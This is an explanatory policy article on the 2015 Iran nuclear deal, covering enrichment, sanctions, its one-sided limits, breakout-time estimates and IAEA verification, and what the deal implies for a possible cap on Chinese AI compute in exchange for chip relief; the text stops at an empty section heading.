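# Iran's 2015 nuclear deal: one-sided limits for sanctions relief, and what it implies for Chinese compute caps

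## Background on uranium enrichment, sanctions and AI chips

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra international inspections, and the other parties lifted many of their economic sanctions. The deal limited only Iran's programme, but every party had obligations. The United States left in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The agreement formally lasted until 18 October 2025, when Iran declared it over. In June 2026, Reuters' *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026) called it "effectively dead".

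The deal is also a precedent for bargains over other technologies with both civil and military uses. In one such bargain over artificial intelligence, China would limit its computing power and the United States would sell it more chips.

### How centrifuges enrich uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different masses. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei. Most reactors and all uranium bombs therefore need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by only about 1%.

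To separate uranium isotopes in a gas centrifuge, operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a rotor that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier uranium-238 molecules crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them into a "cascade", in which the richer gas flows forward to the next machine and the poorer gas flows back to the previous one. Power reactors mostly run on uranium containing up to 5% uranium-235, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons designers want about 90% or more. The same centrifuges can produce all of these; according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a cascade for reactor fuel differs from one for weapons in how the operators connect the machines.

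Separative work units (SWU) measure how much sorting an enrichment job requires, whatever machine does it. To make P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, leaving T kilograms of depleted waste ("tails"), a plant must perform P·V(x_p) + T·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f) SWU. Here x_p, x_t and x_f are the uranium-235 shares of product, tails and feed, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). Physicist John Holdren's May 2026 explainer, *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gives figures for the two most important cases, assuming natural uranium as feed and tails at 0.3%. A kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of feed and 7.29 SWU, while a kilogram of 93% bomb material takes 232 kilograms of feed and 202 SWU.

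Making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. If a state feeds 5% fuel into its centrifuges, each kilogram of 93% uranium takes 19.7 kilograms of that fuel and only 58 more SWU, so 71% of the total work is already done. Counting atoms shows why. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves 7 in 140, which is 5%. The plant then has to remove only about 132 more to reach 93%. At 20%, roughly nine-tenths of the work is done, according to *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, a 2018 report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. At 60%, the highest level Iran has reached, Holdren puts the figure at 97%.

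A power reactor also needs far more enrichment than a bomb. According to Holdren's figures, a large reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, the output of about 2,900 modern Western centrifuges. A simple bomb needs about 10,000 SWU in total and a more efficient design about half that, so a plant big enough to fuel one reactor could instead supply 15 to 30 bombs a year. Before the United States bombed them in June 2025, Iran's plants had a capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel the country's one power reactor, at Bushehr, but enough in theory for at least six bombs a year. Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr.

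This is why negotiators argued more about quantities of centrifuges and uranium than about declared purposes. They usually measured a state's capacity by its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Breakout time shrinks as a state adds centrifuges and as its stock of enriched uranium grows or is enriched further. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon. In October 2013 the US official Wendy Sherman told the Senate that Iran would need as much as a year to make a weapon. Producing the uranium would have taken two to three months of that year, and the deal's limits aimed to lengthen this breakout time to a year.

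### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards

Iran already had nuclear obligations before the 2015 deal, as a member of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which divides its members into two classes. Article IX reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five members qualify, listed here with the dates of their first tests: the United States (1945), Russia (1949, as the Soviet Union), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). Every other member, including Iran, has renounced nuclear weapons. The five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they face no deadline for giving up their own. Article IV gives members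 a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and whether that right covers enrichment became one of the central disputes with Iran.

Non-nuclear members must also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Under their voluntary offer agreements, the IAEA applies safeguards only at facilities that they have offered and it has selected. China, the party that would accept limits in a deal over computing power, is one of the five, so it has always faced looser nuclear rules than Iran.

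Under ordinary safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations against what they find. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. These safeguards are good at detecting the diversion of declared material but poor at finding undeclared plants. To address this gap, a state may sign a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA information about the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and access to more places at short notice, usually 24 hours.

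### How the dispute arose

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, revealed two sites that Iran had not declared. One was an underground enrichment complex at Natanz, and the other was a plant at Arak for heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a country produce plutonium, the other bomb material. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform agreements on AI, describes this as the discovery of an "illegal nuclear program".

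The IAEA's first findings, in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), were narrower. Heavy-water plants fell outside safeguards, and the arrangement then in force required Iran to provide design information for a new plant such as Natanz only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The breaches that the agency listed in June 2003 instead concerned 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991, partly processed, and never reported. Iran said the quantity was too small to require a report, but the agency rejected that interpretation.

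Still, inspectors saw alarming activity at Natanz, where Iran had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant and was building a commercial plant beside it for more than 50,000 centrifuges. In October 2003, Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment temporarily and sign the Additional Protocol. The arrangement broke down in 2005. In January 2006, Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research, and it stopped applying the Protocol that year.

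The matter then went to the UN Security Council. On 31 July 2006 the Council voted 14 to 1 for resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related activity, including research, within a month. Qatar voted against it, objecting to the timing. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) also records that Iran's representative called enrichment a right under the NPT and said the demand violated international law. Iran did not comply, and in December the Council voted unanimously for sanctions. It kept adding to them until resolution 1929 of June 2010, the most sweeping of the series.

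### UN, EU and US sanctions

Iran faced four kinds of sanctions, which differ in whom they bind. UN sanctions bind every member state. The first round, in resolution 1737, was fairly modest. It barred trade with Iran in equipment for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and missiles, and froze the assets of listed people and companies. China voted for it and described the measures as limited and reversible. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the Council agreed to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, and to end them if Iran complied in full.

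EU sanctions bind European firms and anyone doing business in the EU. They began to hurt Iran seriously on 23 January 2012, when the EU banned imports of Iranian crude oil and froze the Iranian central bank's assets in Europe. Existing oil contracts could run until 1 July. The EU said it was targeting the financing of the nuclear programme, in a statement reprinted in The Iran Primer (2012).

US sanctions on Iran come in two forms. Primary sanctions restrict Americans' dealings with Iran and amount to a ban on nearly all trade between the two countries. Secondary sanctions are directed at non-US persons for conduct "entirely outside of U.S. jurisdiction", as the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2016), defines them. The US government cannot forbid a bank in Seoul to handle payments for Iranian oil, but it can shut that bank out of the American financial system, and most banks would give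 up Iranian business to keep their access to the US.

Congress mandated the first secondary sanctions on Iran in 1996, against foreign firms that helped develop its oil fields. From 2010, Congress extended them to Iran's oil exports and other parts of its economy (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Sanctions on Iran*, 2025). One law penalised dealings with Iran's central bank. Another, signed in August 2012, covered many other transactions, including shipments of crude oil (Congressional Research Service, *Iran Sanctions*, 2012).

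Between 2011 and 2015 Iran's crude exports fell by more than half, and it lost access to its foreign exchange reserves abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020) concludes that sanctions contributed to Iran's decision to accept the deal. That seems right, but sanctions had not produced the suspension of enrichment that the Security Council demanded. By November 2013 Iran had about 15,400 first-generation centrifuges in the commercial plant at Natanz, some 8,800 of them enriching uranium. It was also producing uranium enriched to 20%, so each side entered the negotiations with something the other wanted stopped.

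### The talks of 2013 to 2015

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013. On 24 November, Iran and the six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) concluded the Joint Plan of Action, an interim accord that was a smaller version of the 2015 deal. Iran froze most of its programme, stopped enriching above 5%, and diluted its 20% uranium or converted it for reactor fuel. In return, it could bring home $700 million a month of its oil earnings and resume some trade, such as in petrochemicals and gold, though its oil exports had to stay at about 1.1 million barrels a day.

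The parties to the interim accord also agreed that the final deal would include a "mutually defined" enrichment programme with practical limits, whereas the Security Council had demanded a complete halt. The United States insisted that this did not recognise a right to enrich. The negotiators missed two deadlines in 2014, agreed on a framework on 2 April 2015 and finished the text that July. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA certified that Iran had completed its first tasks, and the United States, the EU and the UN stopped applying most of the sanctions that the deal covered.

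### Compute, AI chips and export controls

A comparable deal on AI would limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their models. To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers after each step. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 100 days at 40% of full speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Twice as many chips would finish in half the time, much as a larger centrifuge hall delivers the same SWU sooner. Running the finished model for users also takes compute, and the same chips can do both jobs. A compute cap could therefore limit the operations in any one training run, the number of chips a country holds, or both.

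AI chips are processors that do many multiplications at once and exchange data quickly with memory and with each other. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but far too slowly for a large model. Few companies can make the best AI chips. The American firm Nvidia designs many of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the circuits onto silicon.

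Much of this chain depends on American technology, so the US government can restrict who buys from it. Export controls require a seller to obtain a licence before shipping certain goods to certain destinations. In October 2022 the Department of Commerce introduced broad controls on sales to China of AI chips above set performance levels and of equipment for making advanced chips. It has revised these controls several times since. Some of the rules also cover goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, so, like secondary sanctions, they constrain firms outside the United States.

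Under a deal modeled on Iran's, China would accept a verified cap on its compute. In return, the United States would be obliged to loosen its controls on AI chips, chipmaking equipment or both ("chip relief"), but would accept no cap on its own compute.

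## What was one-sided about the deal's limits

A limit is one-sided if an agreement caps an activity for only one party and the others must give something different in return. The nuclear deal's limits were one-sided because Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium, while the other parties accepted no limit on their own centrifuges and instead owed Iran sanctions relief and technical help.

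The 2015 deal limited only Iran's nuclear program. The six powers that negotiated it with Iran kept their enrichment plants, and five of them kept their nuclear weapons. By contrast, the START treaties and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the nuclear arsenals of both Washington and Moscow, so each government gave up some weapons and faced fewer of the other's.

A one-sided limit also differs from an order. The UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006 and later offered to suspend its sanctions if Iran complied. Iran had never agreed to those terms and could not hold the Council to them, even though the offer looks a little like an exchange. Under the 2015 deal, by contrast, Iran could formally complain that another party had failed to deliver, and could stop carrying out its own commitments if the complaint went unresolved.

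Only the deal's limits were one-sided, since the other parties owed Iran sanctions relief in return. If only Iran had owed anything, the deal would have resembled the terms a victor imposes. In Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal*, Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, gives the example of Iraq, a defeated country to which the Security Council could dictate terms. Iran had not been defeated in 2015, so the other parties had to offer it something.

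The United Arab Emirates accepted a similar one-sided limit before Iran did. In a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium, while the United States continued to enrich uranium itself. According to *False flag*, a 2015 Brookings article by the former US negotiator Richard Nephew, the commitment was for 30 years and the Emirates could ask to review it at any time.

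### What each side owed

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (six powers and the EU), refers in its preamble to "reciprocal commitments". Both sides did make commitments, but of different kinds. Annex I, which lists the nuclear measures, contains dozens of restrictions on Iran and no ceiling on anyone else. Even Germany, which has renounced nuclear weapons as Iran has, accepted no limit on the commercial enrichment plant it hosts.

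The other parties mainly owed Iran sanctions relief, but they also promised nuclear help. Much of it concerned the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. The original design would have produced about 6.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about two bombs, according to a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association (2021), a US group that supported the deal. Iran agreed to remove the reactor's core vessel, fill its openings with concrete, and build a smaller reactor that would yield about 1 kilogram a year. In return, the six powers would help design the new reactor, assist with equipment and finance, and partner with Iran to make the first load of fuel abroad. China took a leading part in planning the conversion.

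The other parties also had duties over fuel. Iran's research reactor in Tehran runs on uranium enriched to almost 20%, which the deal barred Iran from making. Iran was to look for a commercial supplier, and if it found none, the other parties had to supply uranium oxide enriched to 19.75% for as long as the reactor operated. They would deliver about 5 kilograms at a time, sending each new batch only after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had turned the previous one into fuel or into targets for making isotopes. They also agreed to help Iran sell its surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium, to test Iranian fuel in their own laboratories, and to run joint projects in fields from nuclear medicine to fusion.

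Apart from the fuel guarantee, these promises were vaguer than Iran's, which included many numbers that an inspector could check. For Arak, the other parties would "support" purchases and explore possible funding, as far as their national laws allowed. It would be hard to prove that a government had given too little support.

The limits also set Iran apart from other countries without nuclear weapons, since the NPT does not restrict how many centrifuges its members run. In the preamble, the parties agreed to treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state once the deal had been successfully implemented. They also agreed that the deal would set no precedent for any other country.

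### Compliance or bargaining

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think-tank, argued in *Looking Back* (2016) that governments can treat a dispute like Iran's as a question of compliance or as a bargain. In the first approach, one state has broken the rules and the others make it obey. In the second, parties of equal standing look for terms that each considers fair.

The Western powers mostly took the first view. Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, the Security Council had told it to stop enriching, and sanctions would continue until it did. Iran appealed to fairness. Its officials said that American and Israeli sabotage had forced the programme into secrecy, that every country had a right to enrich, and that the nuclear-armed states had not kept their own promise to disarm.

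On the compliance view, sanctions relief rewards misconduct. As Perkovich wrote of that view, "We do not pay a violator of rules to correct its behavior." If the deal is instead a bargain, relief is what Iran receives in exchange for accepting limits.

Perkovich thought that Iran had broken the rules but that bargaining was still necessary, because nobody could reliably enforce them. The IAEA has no clear power to enforce them, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its action. War was the remaining option, and the countries that would have had to fight it did not want to. Once they had decided not to force Iran to give up enrichment, they could get verifiable limits only by negotiating. After losing hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue and trade, Iran kept a restricted programme, and the other side got limits and inspections beyond what other states accept.

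The objection Perkovich took most seriously was that other countries would now demand enrichment too. He replied that few had both the desire and the ability, and he counted only South Korea. Saudi Arabia had a strong motive but lacked the technology, while Turkey had more capability but less motive.

The numbers in the deal support Perkovich's account. The NPT does not set limits of 5,060 centrifuges or 3.67% enrichment. The only binding demand on the scale of Iran's enrichment was the Security Council's demand for none, so limits above zero could come only from negotiation. There would be even less to enforce with Chinese computing power, because no treaty limits how much of it a country may have.

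Later events tested his claim about force more severely. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again on 28 February 2026. The 2025 strikes halted enrichment, but key materials and technology for a bomb survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a memorandum to end the fighting. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that US officials read the draft to journalists and said Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Even after war had damaged the programme, the two governments were again discussing limits on Iran in exchange for sanctions relief.

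### The limits and their durations

Most of the limits expired a fixed time after 16 January 2016, the day the deal took full effect. These expiry dates are known as sunsets. The main limits were as follows.

| Activity | Limit on Iran | Duration | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 first-generation machines (IR-1s), all at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Research on newer centrifuges | Tests with uranium on four types only, in small numbers, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years, with some easing after 8½ | January 2026 |
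| Level of enrichment | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material; at most 1,044 IR-1s, for other uses or idle | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) | None | 15 years | January 2031 |
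| Heavy-water reactors | No new ones | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Plutonium and uranium metal | No production and no metalworking research | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Arak reactor | Redesign to at most 20 megawatts; all used fuel sent abroad | Life of the reactor | None |
| Work on weapon design | No computer models of nuclear explosions, nor other listed activities | Permanent | None |

Some monitoring was to last longer than the limits themselves, for up to 25 years in the case of uranium mining and milling.

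The restrictions on research mattered because centrifuges differ greatly in output. An IR-1 performs roughly 0.9 SWU a year. The physicist Rob Goldston calculated from IAEA data for May 2025 that a cascade of 175 IR-6s, a newer model, performs 912 SWU a year, or about 5.2 per machine. If Iran had replaced its 5,060 IR-1s with IR-6s, it would have had almost six times the capacity with the same number of centrifuges. The deal therefore fixed the model as well as the number. It also slowed the development of replacements by letting Iran test only single machines or small groups of the newer types, and by barring tests of the IR-6 and IR-8 in groups of up to 30 until mid-2024.

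Iran could keep most of the centrifuges it took out of service. It stored them at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and could use the spare IR-1s to replace broken ones. After eight years, it could start making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at first without rotors. The deal's text describes this as a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial enrichment programme.

### How the limits lengthened breakout time

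Corey Hinderstein wrote in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks* (2025) that the limits on enrichment were "built (and sold)" on breakout time. The US government's target was a breakout time of at least a year for the first ten years. Applying the separative-work formula to the numbers in the table gives roughly that result.

The first input is the amount of uranium in a bomb. The IAEA's benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The second is the work needed to make each kilogram, which depends on the value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how well sorted the uranium is. *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts* (Grasso, 2007) gives the equivalent form (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x), with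 both signs reversed. The physicist Paul Dirac developed the idea in 1941. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains that he needed a measure of a machine's performance that did not depend on the gas inside it.

Suppose that Iran starts with natural uranium, at 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves tails at 0.3%. To conserve the uranium-235, each kilogram of 90% product needs

(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kilograms of feed,

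which leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. The separative work is then

1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU.

That is in line with Holdren's figure of 202 SWU for a kilogram of 93% uranium. The total for 27.8 kilograms is about 5,360 SWU. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round figure of 5,000 in a fact sheet on Iran's breakout time. He reported that Iran's IR-1s had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.9 SWU each, the 5,060 permitted machines would perform 4,554 SWU a year and need about 14 months to make a bomb's worth of uranium from natural feed.

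Iran could shorten this by using its permitted stockpile, in which some of the work is already done. Only about two-thirds of the weight of uranium hexafluoride is uranium, so 300 kilograms of the compound contains 203 kilograms of the metal. By the same formula, each kilogram of uranium at 3.67% embodies about 4.66 SWU. An independent calculation by strategicsimplicity, in *Coming Up Short*, uses 4.7. The stockpile is therefore worth about 945 SWU, leaving 4,415 to do:

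4,415 / 4,554 = 0.97 years, or 11.6 months.

This is close to the official figure, but it depends on the assumptions. At 1 SWU per machine it falls to 10.5 months, and at 0.75 it rises to 14. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, counts 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb, which would lower the result to about 10 months. A government could also shorten breakout by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contained 0.4% uranium-235, breakout would take 10.4 months but use about a third more natural uranium per kilogram of product.

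Iran might also add centrifuges during the attempt. *Coming Up Short* starts from 5,000 SWU a year and assumes that Iran installs two more cascades a month. Iran would then have enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb after seven months and need just under two more months to enrich it to 90%, if it could reconfigure all its machines at once. But operators would need time to rearrange cascades built for reactor fuel, and breakdowns would slow them further. The Washington Institute, a think-tank, warns that breakout calculations assume perfect performance, which is unlikely. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the method is not precise enough to distinguish ten months from fourteen.

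Before the deal, the usual estimate was that Iran would need two to three months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Iran had about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges running, another 9,000 installed but idle, and well over 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen estimated that the running machines would have needed six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but Iran could have used its stock of 3.5% uranium instead. Starting from that stock, each kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 71 separative work units (SWU), so a bomb takes about 1,980 SWU and only about 1,150 kilograms of the stored hexafluoride. The running centrifuges would finish in 2.9 months, or all 18,000 in a month and a half. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives a consistent figure of less than two months.

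The same method shows how much each limit contributed:

| | Large stock of 3.5% uranium | 300 kg stock at 3.67% |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s | 2.9 months | 6.5 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 5.2 months | 11.6 months |

Neither limit would have been enough by itself. Cutting only the centrifuges would have given a breakout time of about five months, and cutting only the uranium stock would have given six and a half. The restriction on the centrifuge model mattered just as much, since 5,060 IR-6s with the permitted stock would need only two months.

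Reimposing the 2015 limits now would not restore a one-year breakout time unless Iran also gave up or diluted its more highly enriched uranium. Goldston calculated that all of Iran's 60% uranium, as reported in May 2025, needed only 564 more SWU to reach 90%. In principle, 5,060 IR-1s could do that in about 45 days. In November 2026 Qatar and Pakistan were promoting a new 3.67% limit, according to an Al Arabiya report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). That limit would not by itself restrict the number of centrifuges or remove uranium that Iran has already enriched. Hinderstein doubts that breakout time is still the right measure, because Iran has gained years of experience that no agreement can take away.

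### The dispute over the sunsets

Opponents criticised the expiry dates before the deal was finished. On 3 March 2015 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress that a decade was a "blink of an eye in the life of a nation". He wanted the restrictions to stay in place until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, its support for terrorism and its threats to destroy Israel.

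The critics were right on the technical point. Einhorn, who defended the deal, expected breakout time to be a year or more for the first ten years, then perhaps half a year until year 14, and to drop to a few weeks at some point between years 15 and 20. The parties had accepted this when they agreed that Iran could move towards commercial enrichment. A plant big enough to fuel one large power reactor could do the enrichment for a bomb, 5,360 separative work units (SWU), in 13 days.

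Defenders answered first that expiry dates are normal. Nephew pointed out that the Moscow Treaty was to last ten years and the first START treaty fifteen, and that the NPT originally ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely. The Bush administration had also accepted the idea for Iran in 2008, when it joined the other powers in offering to treat Iran like any other non-nuclear NPT member once they had confidence in its peaceful intentions.

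The comparison with START is weaker than it looks. When a mutual cap like START's expires, both sides are free to build, and each knows that the other can respond in kind. The end of a one-sided limit frees only the limited party, so the others have to restrain it by some other means. Unlike the 2015 deal, the offers made under Bush tied normal treatment to confidence in Iran's programme, not to a date.

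Nephew and Einhorn both argued that the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons and the Additional Protocol would still bind Iran after the deal's limits expired. Einhorn thought that even a few weeks' warning would probably let the United States intervene by force, and he urged the president and Congress to declare that they would. He also doubted that Iran would choose to build a bomb, because US intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that it had not decided to. Still, he would have preferred longer limits. His argument in effect replaces the expired physical limits with deterrence, which is less reassuring to anyone who doubts that a future president would carry out the threat.

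The defenders' best argument was that Iran would never have signed a permanent deal. Nephew wrote that it would not agree to be "a second-class NPT citizen forever". The 2026 talks support his view. Even after two rounds of attacks, the terms under discussion in June would have stopped enrichment for only 15 to 20 years, according to a CBS News report relayed in Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*.

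Defenders also argued, as in The National Interest's *Iran and the Nuclear Sunset Clauses*, that abandoning the deal because its limits would expire meant losing those limits immediately. This is roughly what happened. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, more than four years before any was due to loosen. By late February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated breakout time at 3.8 months. Einhorn had expected it to stay above six months until the deal's second decade.

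Some supporters had hoped to extend the limits later. By 2017 Einhorn was inviting experts to workshops on what he called the deal's "sunset" problem, according to Gulf News' *Flaws of the Iran deal out in the open*. The Biden administration wanted to restore the deal and then negotiate longer restrictions, but Iran refused to commit to such talks, according to Brookings (2022). Iran had little reason to agree because it would regain its freedom by waiting, so anyone who wanted longer limits would have had to offer it something new.

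## How inspectors verified the limits

Under the deal, the IAEA checked that Iran's declared plants stayed within their limits by counting, weighing and measuring things whose location it already knew. It also looked for plants and uranium that Iran had not declared, which it had to find before it could measure them.

The IAEA was more confident about Iran's declared plants than about possible hidden ones. In its quarterly reports, it wrote that it continued to verify that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, while its evaluation of whether Iran had undeclared material "remained ongoing". The IAEA settles that question only when it draws a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use. This has taken five to seven years on average for countries with complex programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service. The IAEA never reached that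 conclusion for Iran. Yet James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, said in March 2015 that if Iran made weapons-grade uranium, it would more likely do so in secret facilities.

### From the uranium mill to the centrifuge

Under the deal's monitoring rules, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reprints in full, inspectors tracked uranium through each stage of processing. Mills turn ore into a concentrate, and a conversion plant at Isfahan turns the concentrate into the gas that is fed into centrifuges. Ordinary safeguards require full accounting only once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making, but the deal's monitoring began with the concentrate. For 25 years, Iran had to let the IAEA confirm that all the concentrate it produced or imported went to Isfahan.

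The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz for 15 years, and inspectors could visit the plants there daily on request. They had the same right at Fordow, where they checked that no nuclear material was present. Between visits, they relied on instruments. On-line enrichment monitors continuously calculated the enrichment level from the radiation emitted by uranium-235 in the pipes and the pressure and temperature of the gas. Previously, inspectors had to take samples and send them to a laboratory. Electronic seals transmitted their status to the inspectors' offices on site.

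Frequent checks made the one-year breakout time useful. If inspectors noticed within days that operators were enriching above 3.67% or rearranging the cascades, other governments would have most of the year left to respond.

Some rules made cheating physically harder. Iran had to weld the pipes of its IR-6 and IR-8 research cascades so that the enriched and depleted streams recombined, leaving operators no enriched uranium to withdraw. The IAEA also had to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran could replace it with one from the monitored store at Natanz.

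The deal also covered the manufacture of centrifuges, which ordinary safeguards mostly don't cover because centrifuges contain no uranium until they are used. It focused on two parts that are hard to make, the spinning rotor tubes and the bellows, which are thin, flexible joints that connect the tubes. For 20 years, Iran had to declare every tube and bellows it owned, let inspectors count and number them, and report each change. It also had to declare the machine tools that shape these parts, and the IAEA could monitor the tools continuously. Inspectors also sampled and tested the carbon fibre for new rotors.

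Iran agreed to raise the number of designated inspectors, who were cleared to work in the country but not permanently stationed there, to between 130 and 150 within nine months. It promised them long-term visas but could refuse nationals of countries with which it had no diplomatic relations, including Americans. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. Under modified Code 3.1, it had to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The whole operation cost the International Atomic Energy Agency about €9.2 million a year.

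### The procurement channel

For ten years, Iran could import listed nuclear goods only through a procurement channel. The channel also covered goods with both nuclear and other uses, known as dual-use goods, if they were meant for Iran's nuclear programme or for civilian industry. The exporter's government submitted a proposal naming the item, the buyer, and the place and purpose of use. A working group of the six powers and Iran then had up to 30 working days to decide, and one objection usually stopped the sale. Two members could refer a blocked proposal to the Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal and included all eight parties, but the commission could approve the sale only by consensus. Approved proposals went to the Security Council, which had five working days to reject them.

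After delivery, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used specifically nuclear items, and the exporting country could check how Iran used dual-use goods.

The procurement channel made smuggling easier to prove. A vacuum pump or a batch of carbon fibre can have an innocent purpose, and inspectors could argue with Iran for months about what it was for. Under the channel, importing a listed item without approval was itself a breach, so inspectors could instead check whether the sale had been approved.

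By December 2017 the Security Council had received 37 proposals to supply Iran with nuclear-related goods through the deal's procurement channel. It had approved 24 and rejected three, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2016, IAEA officials told US government auditors that exporting countries still needed to learn their obligations and report their data in a standard form. The channel also depended on national customs officers to catch sellers who never applied for approval.

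### What a secret programme would have needed

Inspectors could not search all of Iran, but the overlapping checks made a secret programme harder to supply. Based on the figures used earlier for breakout time, Iran would need about six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,360 SWU to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium at a hidden plant. Doing so in a year would take about 1,030 IR-6 centrifuges or nearly 6,000 IR-1s.

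To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to take uranium from a monitored mill, open a secret mine or smuggle the uranium in. It would have needed a second hidden plant to convert the uranium into gas, because the IAEA was monitoring the conversion plant at Isfahan. It would also have needed at least a thousand centrifuge rotors, made on undeclared machine tools from materials bought outside the deal's procurement channel. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, argued in September 2015 that Iran would need a "completely secret nuclear supply chain" and could not get away with it.

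Kerry's argument is strong if the checks are independent. If Iran had to get past four checks and had an even chance at each, it would get past all four only one time in 16. But a single evasion can sometimes defeat several checks. Any rotors that Iran had made and hidden before it gave the IAEA its first inventory would have escaped all the later monitoring of its workshops. If Iran had diverted enriched uranium from Natanz, it would not have needed a secret mine or conversion plant, although Natanz was the most closely watched site in the country.

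### How inspectors could reach a disputed site

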